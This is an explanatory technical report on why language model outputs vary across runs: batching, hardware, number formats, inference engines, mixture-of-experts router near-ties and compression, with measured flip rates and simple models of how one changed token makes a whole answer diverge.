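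Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements support the batch explanation. They ran each text alone twice and found no flips. When they ran the same texts in a batch of 32 in FP16, 62 of 32,640 next-token choices changed. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced the same number of flips and the same spread of perturbations. This suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three sizes, since random timing would have made the results vary.

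### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The 8 "New York City" completions account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from the "Queens" completions, which diverged from one another later.

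The researchers then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that the earlier differences came from changes in the order of addition. The test used a single prompt, so the figure of 80 isn't a typical rate.

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, repeated the comparison on a larger set of 3,380 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and programming. He ran Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Restarting the program and resubmitting the questions in the same order changed the text of 24.6% of the responses. Shuffling the questions, so that different ones shared a batch, changed 29.0%. Only 1.4% of answers switched between right and wrong after a restart, and 1.7% after shuffling. With batch-invariant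 kernels, no text changed in either test.

Rane also tested seven settings that affect speed and would never change the output if arithmetic were exact. One of them stores and reuses the calculations for text that several prompts share. Each setting changed between 28% and 31% of the texts with ordinary kernels, about as many as shuffling did, but none changed any text with batch-invariant kernels. By contrast, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16 changed 58% of the texts even with batch-invariant kernels. Fixing the order of addition can't undo that change, because the stored numbers are different.

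### Twelve hardware and batch settings

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can control the batch size, but their results may still change on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues measured this with four open models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

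The table shows the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and length (in tokens) across the 12 setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The first two models are the reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
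| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The reasoning models varied far more, partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while the other two models could write at most 2,048.

The first figure, which the paper's abstract presents as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation rather than the gap between the best and worst setups, which must have been larger. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points. One AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so the best and worst setups must have differed by at least six correct answers, or 20 points. Two researchers who each tested this model once could have reported scores that far apart without either making a mistake.

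But the figure probably overstates how much the model usually varies. If a fair coin decided whether each of the 30 answers was right, the standard deviation across setups would be √(30 × ¼) = 2.74 answers, or 9.1 points. The model presumably gets some problems right or wrong every time, which would make the spread smaller unless its answers to different problems tended to change together. The figure is also the largest of 60 that Yuan and colleagues report (four models, five problem sets and three number formats), and each is calculated from only 12 scores. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

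Changing only the batch size changed this model's scores. In BF16, the standard deviation of its AIME'24 scores across batch sizes was 3.3 points on two L40S chips, 13.5 on four L40S chips, 5.8 on two A100 chips and 5.1 on four A100 chips. Each figure comes from just three scores, so they don't show which hardware is more stable.

FP32 removed most of the variation. On MATH500, the same model's text differed between at least two of the 12 setups for 99.6% of problems in BF16 and 86% in FP16. In FP32, it differed for 5.8% of problems according to the appendix and 2.2% according to the main text.

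### Inference software as a hidden setting

An inference engine, such as vLLM, is a program that runs a trained model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference program, the Hugging Face library transformers. They used five models and four benchmarks, kept the chip, number format and prompts the same, and processed one request at a time with greedy decoding.

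The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with transformers, but only 61.9% with an engine called Ollama.

Rounding explains little of this gap. Ollama added a marker to the start of the prompt even when the researchers set it to leave the prompt unchanged. By default, it also lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, which hurts accuracy when a model has to repeat numbers in its working. Removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. A third program, LMDeploy, scored 73.5%, and removing its extra marker added 4.7 points. The remaining three engines came within 0.25 points of transformers. So the headline figure mostly reflects hidden changes to the prompt and the decoding rule, which users can correct once they know about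 them.

Smaller differences remained after the researchers aligned these settings. For example, they turned off the reuse of stored calculations and retested the same DeepSeek model on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Its score rose by 3.5 points (seven questions) with Ollama and fell by 0.5 points (one question) with another engine, llama.cpp. No numerical shortcut consistently raised or lowered scores. We would expect this if rounding changes the result only when two options are nearly tied, since it can favor either one.

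Pape and colleagues also found a case where thread timing does matter. When two tokens had exactly the same logit, LMDeploy's parallel search for the largest logit could return either one, depending on which part of the search finished first. Making it always choose the lower-numbered token changed the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points. This is consistent with Thinking Machines' account of the forward pass, because the search runs after it, when the program picks the token. Batch size can't explain all the variation between runs. With vLLM processing one request at a time, Qwen3 30B's score on the same science questions still had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over 12 runs.

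Replacing one part of a single engine can also change its output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) replaced only the part of the software that computes attention, and the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts.

The choice of engine can also affect safety tests. When Pape and colleagues measured how often harmful requests got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards, the success rate varied by 8.9 points between engines. They traced the causes of differences between engines only on the mathematics and science benchmarks, so it's unclear how much of this variation came from hidden defaults.

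Readers of research papers often can't check which engine produced a result. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran language models themselves. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine.

### Near-ties inside mixture-of-experts models

If every layer of a network is smooth, a rounding error can flip an output only at the final comparison of logits. Many recent models, including the one in the Feynman test, also make comparisons inside the network. These mixture-of-experts models have layers that contain many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and activates only the k highest-scoring ones. The layer's output is a weighted sum of their results:

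y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x),

where x is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i and gᵢ is its weight. A model without experts is called dense.

The router has a threshold between the last expert it selects and the first one it leaves out. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, gives an example with two experts per token. One program selects experts 2 and 7, while another running the same model selects 2 and 8. This can happen when experts 7 and 8 have almost the same score.

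The swap makes the layer's output jump. At an exact tie, experts 7 and 8 would get the same weight g, so replacing expert 7 with expert 8 changes the output by g · (E₈(x) − E₇(x)). The two experts are different networks, so this change stays about the same size however small the rounding error that caused it. A dense network with smooth layers has no such jumps. If the router selects eight experts and their weights add up to 1, the expert at the threshold has the smallest weight, at most one eighth. If the router selects only one expert, a swap replaces the layer's entire output.

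The best-known measurements of how often this happens come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the model. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the routers' choices in two such programs. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,048 mathematics problems in the first program, and the second then processed the same texts.

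About 10% of routing choices differed. Because each token passes through dozens of layers, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer, and the average token did so in about six. The comparison involves two separately written programs, so these rates don't measure how often routing changes when a single server's load varies.

Ma and colleagues also tested how much routing affects the model's output. They compared the two programs' token probabilities using a standard measure of difference, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The difference was about 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for a dense model. When the second program reused the experts recorded by the first, a method called routing replay, the figure for the mixture-of-experts model fell to 0.00075. Replay thus removed almost 90% of the excess over the dense model, which suggests that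 expert swaps caused most of that excess.

During training, this mismatch makes the model learn from answers that the updated network would have scored differently, which can cause training to collapse. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes routing replay as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable.

*IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) measured the effect of rounding more directly by introducing rounding-sized differences into some of the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and leaving everything else the same. The router then selected a different expert in 15.8% of its choices, mostly at near-ties. Computing the router's scores in FP32 reduced this only to 13.5%, presumably because the numbers reaching the router had already changed.

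Gu and colleagues also showed that something unrelated to the prompt can trigger these swaps on a personal machine. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, llama.cpp runs some experts on the GPU and the rest on the main processor, which rounds differently. By default, it chooses how many to run on the GPU based on how much GPU memory is free at startup. When they started it while an idle program was occupying 4 GiB of that memory, only 3 of 16 mathematics answers stayed the same over their first 2,048 tokens. When they restarted it without the idle program, all 16 original answers came back. The software was deterministic, but its output depended on what else was in the GPU's memory. Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't prevent this, because they don't make the two processors round alike.

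Router near-ties may become more common as developers divide models into more experts. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models with the same total size but 8 to 64 experts. She counted a choice as a near-tie if the scores on either side of the threshold differed by less than 1% of the spread of that token's scores. The share of near-ties rose from 2.7% with 8 experts to 23% with 64. She also compared training runs that differed only in rounding. After 16 training steps, the 10% of choices with the smallest gaps had flipped 65 to 130 times as often as the rest.

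## When a perturbation flips an output, and how often

Changes in batch size, hardware and software all shift a model's logits slightly. Most of these shifts don't change the output because they are too small to close the gap between two options.

### The flip condition

Call the option with the largest logit a, and let v be any rival. If z stands for the logits, the rival starts out behind by z(a) − z(v). A perturbation then adds Δ(a) to the leader's logit and Δ(v) to the rival's. The rival overtakes the leader if

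z(v) + Δ(v) > z(a) + Δ(a),

which rearranges to

Δ(v) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(v).

The left side is how much the rival gains on the leader, and the right side is the original gap between them. The top choice changes exactly when at least one rival gains more than its original gap. If two options tie, the program's tie-breaking rule determines the choice.

In the earlier textbook example, the logits were 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the" and 0.1 for "your". Raising "the" by 0.2 and lowering "all" by 0.2 changes the difference between them by 0.4, which is more than the gap of 0.3, so the output flips from "all" to "the". "Your" would have to gain more than 1.1 relative to "all" to overtake it.

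The condition also shows which outputs cannot flip. If no logit changes by more than ε, a rival can gain at most 2ε on the leader, by rising ε while the leader falls ε. An output with a margin above 2ε therefore cannot flip. With ε = 0.1, "all", which leads by 0.3, stays ahead. With ε = 0.2, it could fall behind, but only if its logit falls and the rival's rises by a combined total of more than 0.3.

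This guarantee is usually too cautious, because ε has to cover the largest change among tens of thousands of tokens, and the token that changes most is rarely one of the top two. Du and colleagues compared the logits of TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and FP16 and found a typical change of 0.026 nats per logit. If the changes to two logits are unrelated, the gap between them typically changes by √2 times as much, or 0.037 nats. Du and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts a flip whenever the gap between the top two tokens changes by more than the margin. The rule was right at 88% of the steps they examined for TinyLlama and 89% for a larger Qwen model.

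Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran texts in a batch of 32 in FP16, and the flips they found fit the condition well. All 62 occurred among the 1,405 steps with a margin below 0.05 nats, and none among the other 31,235. Only 4.4% of these small-margin steps flipped, because the perturbation also has to be large enough and shift the scores toward the runner-up. About half of the perturbations in 16-bit formats were exactly zero, because an error much smaller than one rounding step usually disappears when the computer stores the result.

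### How many tokens are close to a tie

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues measured margins at 2.6 million token positions in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). They used three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which answered mathematics and science questions with greedy decoding. The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. Even at 4 nats, the top token is 55 times as probable as the second. But about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and about 1 in 10,000 were within 0.001 nats.

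Below 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a margin smaller than x was close to a straight line:

P(margin < x) ≈ ρx,

with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. A straight line means that the margins are spread evenly over this short range. There is nothing special about an exact tie that would make models avoid it, just as there is no shortage of people whose height is within a millimeter of 170 cm. About half as many people are within half a millimeter, and about a tenth as many within a tenth of a millimeter.

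If a perturbation shifts margins by 0.01 nats and ρ = 0.1, about 0.1% of positions are at risk. Making the arithmetic ten times as precise reduces the shift to 0.001 nats and the share at risk to 0.01%. Each tenfold gain in precision leaves one tenth of the flips, so repeating it never removes them all. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no precision is completely safe unless the two computations agree exactly.

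Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's counts for different number formats agree with this. In one comparison of 32,640 steps, batching caused 320 flips in BF16 and 45 in FP16. FP16 perturbations are 8 times smaller, so if flips are proportional to perturbation size, FP16 should have 40. FP32 has much finer rounding steps, but accumulated errors span more of them, so the typical perturbation was about 870 times smaller than in FP16. That predicts about 0.05 flips. There were none, but with so few expected, this doesn't prove that flips are impossible.

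The value of ρ depends on the model and the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's model was much smaller than Cooper and colleagues' and predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles. In the FP16 test with 62 flips, 4.3% of its margins were below 0.05 nats. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.9, five times the top of Cooper and colleagues' range. Ordinary prose often allows several equally good next words, while a step in a calculation usually allows only one, so a flip rate measured on one kind of text can be far off for another.

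### From one token to a whole answer

Cooper and colleagues combine the margins with the size of the shift to estimate how often a token flips. If a perturbation changes the margin by an amount Δ, only positions with a margin below |Δ| are at risk. They assume that half of the shifts favor the runner-up and half favor the leader, so the probability of a flip at each token is

p = ½ · P(margin < |Δ|) ≈ ½ρ|Δ|,

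averaged over the shifts that occur. An answer of L tokens stays the same only if none of them flips, which has a probability of (1 − p)^L if the tokens are independent. The probability that the answer diverges is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^L.

The measurements compared three types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, L40S and H100), which add numbers in different orders. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063 nats. When the GPUs kept the weights in BF16 but did the arithmetic in FP32, the median shift between the A100 and the L40S fell to 0.000018 nats. The table below applies the formula with ρ = 0.1 to these two shifts and to two values between them.

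| Shift in the margin (nats) | Flip probability per token | Answers of 1,000 tokens that diverge | Answers of 10,000 tokens that diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 (BF16) | 0.0032 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0063 | 0.00032 | 27% | 96% |
| 0.00063 | 0.000032 | 3% | 27% |
| 0.000018 (FP32 arithmetic) | 0.0000009 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The first tenfold reduction in the shift removes nine tenths of the flips per token, but the share of 1,000-token answers that diverge falls only from 96% to 27%, because most of the answers had several chances to flip and a single flip is enough to make an answer diverge. Making the answers ten times as long cancels out a tenfold gain in precision.

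The next table shows the measured percentage of problems on which at least two of the three GPUs gave different texts.

| Problem set | Llama-3.2-3B, BF16 | Llama-3.2-3B, FP32 arithmetic | Qwen3-4B, BF16 | Qwen3-4B, FP32 arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, BF16 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, FP32 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.6 | 0 | 70.8 | 0.23 | 88.9 | 0.15 |
| MATH500 | 79.6 | 0 | 83.6 | 0 | 93.0 | 0.40 |
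| AIME'24 | 86.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPQA | 30.8 | 0 | 99.5 | 0.51 | 100 | 0.51 |

The BF16 figures range from 31% to 100%, and the FP32 figures are below 0.6%. The agreement is good for such a simple formula. Cooper and colleagues also applied the formula to the full measured distributions of margins and shifts. Across the 18 combinations of model, problem set and method that showed any divergence, the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate.

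The formula predicts that the first flip occurs after 1/p tokens on average, which is about 320 tokens for ρ = 0.1 and 190 for ρ = 0.17. In the BF16 runs that diverged, the first flip occurred after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and the problem set. Part of the difference arises because any flip in a short answer must occur early.

The flip rate depends on how often a perturbation occurs as well as on its size. Running the same model repeatedly on a single GPU gave fewer differences. Cooper and colleagues changed only the random seed, which greedy decoding ignores, but up to 25% of the comparisons still diverged because the batches varied. The margin was identical to the last bit at 95% to 99% of positions. If, say, 3% of positions shift by as much as they do between GPUs, p falls to about 0.0001 and about 9% of 1,000-token answers diverge.

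Two supposedly identical runs can differ in their prompts as well as in rounding. Llama-3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, and when a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts diverged that would otherwise have matched. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date for the results above.

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that tokens are independent, but data from Khan and R support that assumption over short distances. They compared normal decoding with a faster method that checks several guessed tokens at once, and found that 32% of outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. If 32% of the remaining outputs had diverged over the second 64 tokens, the total would have been 54%, which is close to the observed 60%.

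But Du and colleagues found no such growth when they moved from school mathematics problems with answers of up to 256 tokens to harder problems with answers of up to 1,024. For TinyLlama, 59% of answers differed between BF16 and FP16 on the first set and 56% on the second. They suggest that the rate had already leveled off. This could happen if near-ties are concentrated in certain answers, so that most of those answers diverge early and the rest are unusually unlikely to diverge. The second set had only 50 problems, though, and the two sets may differ in more than length.

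### Changing the arithmetic to test the explanation

Flips are correlated with small margins, but small margins may not be the cause. Arithmetic errors may be larger on difficult tokens, which also have small margins. Du and colleagues checked this by having TinyLlama answer 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16. The outputs matched for 41 problems and diverged for 59.

The rounding error was no larger where the outputs diverged. Just before the final steps of the network, the distance between the BF16 and FP16 numbers was 1.02 in the diverging cases and 1.14 in the matching ones. The part of the error affecting the gap between the top two tokens was about the same in both groups (0.025 and 0.026). But the average margin, measured at the same steps as those distances, was 0.039 nats in the diverging cases and 5.7 nats in the matching ones.

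They then changed parts of the computation and compared the results with predictions they say they made in advance. In the third and fourth changes below, the program recomputed the logits only at steps with a margin under 0.001 nats.

| Change | Predicted effect on agreement | Outputs that matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41% |
| Round all logits to multiples of 0.001 before comparing them | None | 41% |
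| Multiply all logits by a constant | None | 41% |
| Recompute only the top few logits in FP32 | Increase | 63% |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 | Same increase | 63% |
| Also do the normalization before the logits in FP32 | Decrease | 44% |

All five predictions were correct. Rounding to multiples of 0.001 has no effect because the two formats typically disagree by 0.026 nats, which is too much for the rounding to remove most disagreements. Recomputing just two logits works as well as recomputing all 32,000 because the third-ranked token's logit is usually too low for it to be chosen. The recomputation ran on 30 of the 59 diverging problems and made 22 of them match. In the other 29, the margin at the first difference was above the cutoff.

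Making two runs more accurate doesn't necessarily make them more alike, and agreement depends on the difference between them. This is how the last row can occur even though FP32 is more accurate. Suppose exact arithmetic would put "dog" ahead of "cat" by 0.01 nats. Rounding favors "cat" by 0.03 nats in BF16 and by 0.02 in FP16, so both runs output "cat". A partial correction reduces these errors to 0.015 and 0.005. Both runs are now closer to the exact result, but BF16 still outputs "cat" while FP16 outputs "dog".

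Du and colleagues describe the partly corrected computation as a third path that need not match either of the original two. It can introduce a difference at a step where the outputs used to agree, and the texts then diverge. Recomputing the logits in FP32 at every step also did slightly worse than recomputing them only at near-ties (60% against 63%). These experiments are stronger evidence for the drop in agreement than for its cause, because they don't show which steps flipped when the normalization changed.

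When both runs used the same FP32 weights and did all their arithmetic in FP32, all of their outputs matched. When they did all the arithmetic in FP32 but stored the weights in different 16-bit formats, 88% matched. The other 12% differed because rounding the same weights to BF16 and to FP16 produces two slightly different models.

Du and colleagues also looked for where the BF16 and FP16 runs diverge. They took 34 flips that they could reproduce in a single step and replaced the numbers at one point in the BF16 network with those from the FP16 run. After most layers, this switched the output to the FP16 token in about 36% of cases, compared with 65% after the last layer and 71% after the final normalization. Much of the decisive rounding therefore happens near the end of the network. This fits poorly with their rough estimate that the final multiplication, which produces the logits, causes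 about 98% of the change in them. If it did, replacing its input should have had much less effect.

Tokens that flip also tend to be ones the model settles on late. Du and colleagues converted the numbers after each layer into provisional logits and found that, two layers before the end, the final token already ranked first in 90% of cases where the outputs matched but only 39% of cases where they diverged.

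### Exact ties and margins of 0.125 nats

In 30 of the 59 problems that diverged, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal, so the median margin was zero. The paper also gives the median as about 0.00001, probably because that figure comes from a plot with a logarithmic scale, which can't show zero. Cooper and colleagues, Khan and R, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty all found a median of 0.125 nats.

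BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so the smallest nonzero margin between two logits in this range is 0.125 nats. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found spacings of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats in 19 open models. The top two logits were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of decoding steps.

The difference between the medians probably comes from what the researchers compared. If two BF16 runs choose different tokens, those tokens can't be tied in both runs, because a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the same one each time. At least one run must have a margin of one step or more. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, whose steps are eight times finer. FP16 can therefore separate two tokens that BF16 scores as equal, and the output flips when BF16's tie-breaking rule picks the token that FP16 scores lower.

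In Khan and R's experiments, exact ties accounted for only some of the flips between BF16 runs. With their faster decoding method, 27 of 45 outputs differed from the normal ones. When the program went back to the normal method at every exact tie, 15 still differed. When it went back at every margin of 0.125 nats or less, the number of differing outputs fell from 61 out of 100 to zero.

Larger perturbations also tend to flip outputs at larger margins. Cooper and colleagues found median margins of 0.00001 to 0.00007 nats for the few flips that remained with FP32 arithmetic. Du and colleagues tested a larger perturbation by computing only TinyLlama's final multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format with 3 fraction bits, and comparing the outputs with BF16. The share of outputs that diverged was 70%, up from 59% in the comparison with FP16, and the median margin at the first difference was 0.0625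 nats.

### Flips caused by compression

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits or deleting some weights. Compression changes the logits much more than a different order of addition does. Felicio measured the resulting flips in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of the 19 models. Each copy processed the same text as the original and output a next token at every position, so a flip at one position couldn't affect later ones.

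The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If the original model gives three tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, and a compressed copy gives them 45%, 45% and 10%, the total variation is 5%. The ratio of the flipped share to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

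A simple case shows why the flip probability and the total variation are so close. Suppose only two tokens compete and margins of every size are equally common, with ρ of them per nat. A small shift Δ in the margin m moves about q(1 − q) · |Δ| of probability between the tokens, where q = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the leader's probability. As m goes from 0 to infinity, q rises from ½ to 1, and the integral of q(1 − q) over m is ½. The total variation is therefore ½ρ|Δ|, which is also the flip probability from Cooper and colleagues' formula. In real models, large margins are less common than small ones, which raises the ratio of flip probability to total variation, and other tokens also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these two effects largely cancel.

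Felicio's data also support the assumption that half of all shifts favor the runner-up. Among positions with margins under 1 nat, compression reduced the margin in a median of 50.4% of cases.

Reports on compressed models more often give the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) than the number of flips. KL is the average of ln(p/q) over tokens drawn from the original model, where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. The number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL. Doubling a small change in the logits doubles the shift in the margin but quadruples KL, because KL is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Reducing KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of flips. Compared with ordinary 4-bit compression, three Gemma models trained to tolerate 4-bit storage had 29% to 57% of the KL but 55% to 77% of the flips.

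The number of flips at the same KL can vary by a factor of up to four, depending on the model and the text. On mathematics problems, a few uncertain tokens contribute most of the KL, so the average may be high even when few decisions change. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of pairs, while the one with the lower total variation had more flips in only 1.3%.

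Flips and total variation are nearly equal in the data, but the mathematics allows many more flips than compression normally causes. Felicio registered predictions before testing new text and new models. On computer code, the ratio between the two was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. In a later test of three new models, it fell to 0.91 for one of them on code.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router's choices between experts can also be nearly tied. In two such models, the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out was less than 0.1 nats in 62% to 79% of the router's choices. Only about 1% of the token choices that Cooper and colleagues measured were that close. At 4 bits per weight, changes of expert accounted for 7% to 15% of the flipped tokens in most of the cases Felicio tested. At 8 bits, where there are far fewer flips, they accounted for 48%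 to 66%.

Compression can also flip the verdicts of reward models, which score answers so that a developer can tell which of two is better. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats the effect of compression on the difference between the two scores as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If the original difference is m and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the probability of a flip is

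Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives 50% at a tie, 16% when the difference equals σ and 2.3% when it is twice σ. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred at differences of less than 2σ. The formula typically predicted 20% to 45% more flips than there were, so real compression noise is somewhat less harmful than the bell curve suggests.

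The same test on three general chat models acting as judges shows that the share of verdicts reversed depends heavily on how many comparisons are close. For Qwen2.5-7B, 33% of the comparisons were within 2σ of a tie, and compression reversed 6.4% of the verdicts. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 90% were that close, and compression reversed 37.6%.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. When 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts flipped, 96 went from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points. Similar flip rates can also affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compressed Gemma-3-4B using two methods of deleting weights, which flipped nearly the same share of its answers to mathematics problems. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

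## How one changed token leads to a different answer or action

In normal use, unlike in Felicio's tests, a language model continues from whatever it has just written, so a changed token alters the input to every later step.

### From one token to a different text

Suppose two runs of the same prompt have produced identical text so far, and their logits differ only in the last digits. At a near-tie, one run picks "Queens" and the other picks "New", as in the test about Richard Feynman's birthplace. Each run then continues from its own token. After "New" the most likely token is "York", and after "Queens" it is a comma. Both choices may have wide margins, so switching to exact arithmetic after the split wouldn't bring the two texts back together.

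The network also stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Attention compares the current token with the stored keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values using those weights. The computation for every later token therefore uses the keys and values for "Queens" in one run and those for "New" in the other.

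In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often flips occur and what happens to the stored numbers. They ran five open models in BF16 with greedy decoding and compared each request in a batch with a reference run that always adds numbers in the same order. They counted flips only at synchronous steps, which are the positions up to and including the first difference between the two texts. After that, the two runs continue from different texts, so a mismatch is no longer evidence about rounding.

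Counting every mismatch after the first difference between two outputs would greatly inflate the flip rate. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026), a study of a setting that discourages repeated words, found that two continuations stay about 99% different after they diverge. If two 1,000-token texts first differ at token 201, a token-by-token comparison would count about 790 mismatches, even though a single flip may have caused them all.

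The first three columns of figures below give the share of synchronous steps that flipped on two sets of mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The "jump" columns show how many times larger the difference in the last layer's stored numbers became at the first flip.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | Jump in keys | Jump in values | Flips between the top two tokens |
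|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 0.45% | 0.59% | 60× | 82× | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.51% | 41× | 44× | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 0.86% | 1.27% | 12× | 17× | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.84% | 28× | 30× | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 1.02% | 1.09% | 23× | 39× | 69.7% |

A rate of 0.48% means one flip every 208 tokens on average. In most of the tests, Chu and colleagues filled each batch with copies of one prompt. When they mixed different prompts, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was similar (0.53%).

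In the first four models, the reference run's token always ranked among the top three in the batched run. In the DeepSeek model, this was true of only 77% of flips, and in about 10% the token ranked below 50th, which an ordinary near-tie can't easily explain.

Before the first flip, the difference in the stored keys stayed roughly level from token to token. The median trend was at most 0.007 per token in every model, compared with typical differences of 0.37 to 1.37. A trend at that limit would add 0.7 over 100 tokens, so the measurements rule out fast growth more firmly than slow drift. The difference jumps at the flip because the two runs now store records of two different words, which would differ in any comparison, and not because the network suddenly amplified a rounding error.

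Chu and colleagues also tested whether the flips cause all the later differences between runs. At each flip, they replaced the token and its stored keys and values with those from the reference run, and left the rest of the computation alone. Every answer then matched the reference to the end. The four models averaged only 0.93 to 2.35 replacements per answer. This experiment requires knowing the reference run in advance, whereas the remedy they built from it uses margins to estimate which steps are risky.

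### Changed wording and changed answers

Two different texts can still produce the same result. A program works the same way if a variable has a different name or a comment is worded differently. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval in BF16 and in FP16, only 26.2% of the texts matched, but the programs' test results agreed for 97.6% of the tasks. The model solved about half of the tasks, so the agreement doesn't come from failing all of them.

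The same model was much less stable on school mathematics. Of 100 GSM8K problems, it got nine right only in BF16 and ten right only in FP16, so 19 answers changed between right and wrong even though the accuracy scores, 27% and 28%, were almost the same. For Llama-3.2-3B, which got 66% right, only 2% of the problems changed. Du and colleagues prompted the Llama model in its own chat format but used a bare prompt by default, so the gap may reflect the prompt format as well as the model.

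Flips in calculations may do more damage because they often change numbers. Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as among all tokens. A wrong digit early in a calculation carries through to the answer, unlike a change from "so" to "therefore".

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes changes in wording from changes in substance more directly, though it starts from a larger perturbation. The researchers suppressed one word of the prompt and compared Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to GSM8K problems before and after. In 45.3% of cases, the first word that differed was a number, a logical term or the name of something. Another language model, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as changed in 29.4% of cases and only rephrased in the rest. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases. Wrong answers became right more often than the reverse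 (13.5% against 4.6%), but this doesn't mean that random flips improve answers, because the comparison covers only problems where the method had found a word to suppress.

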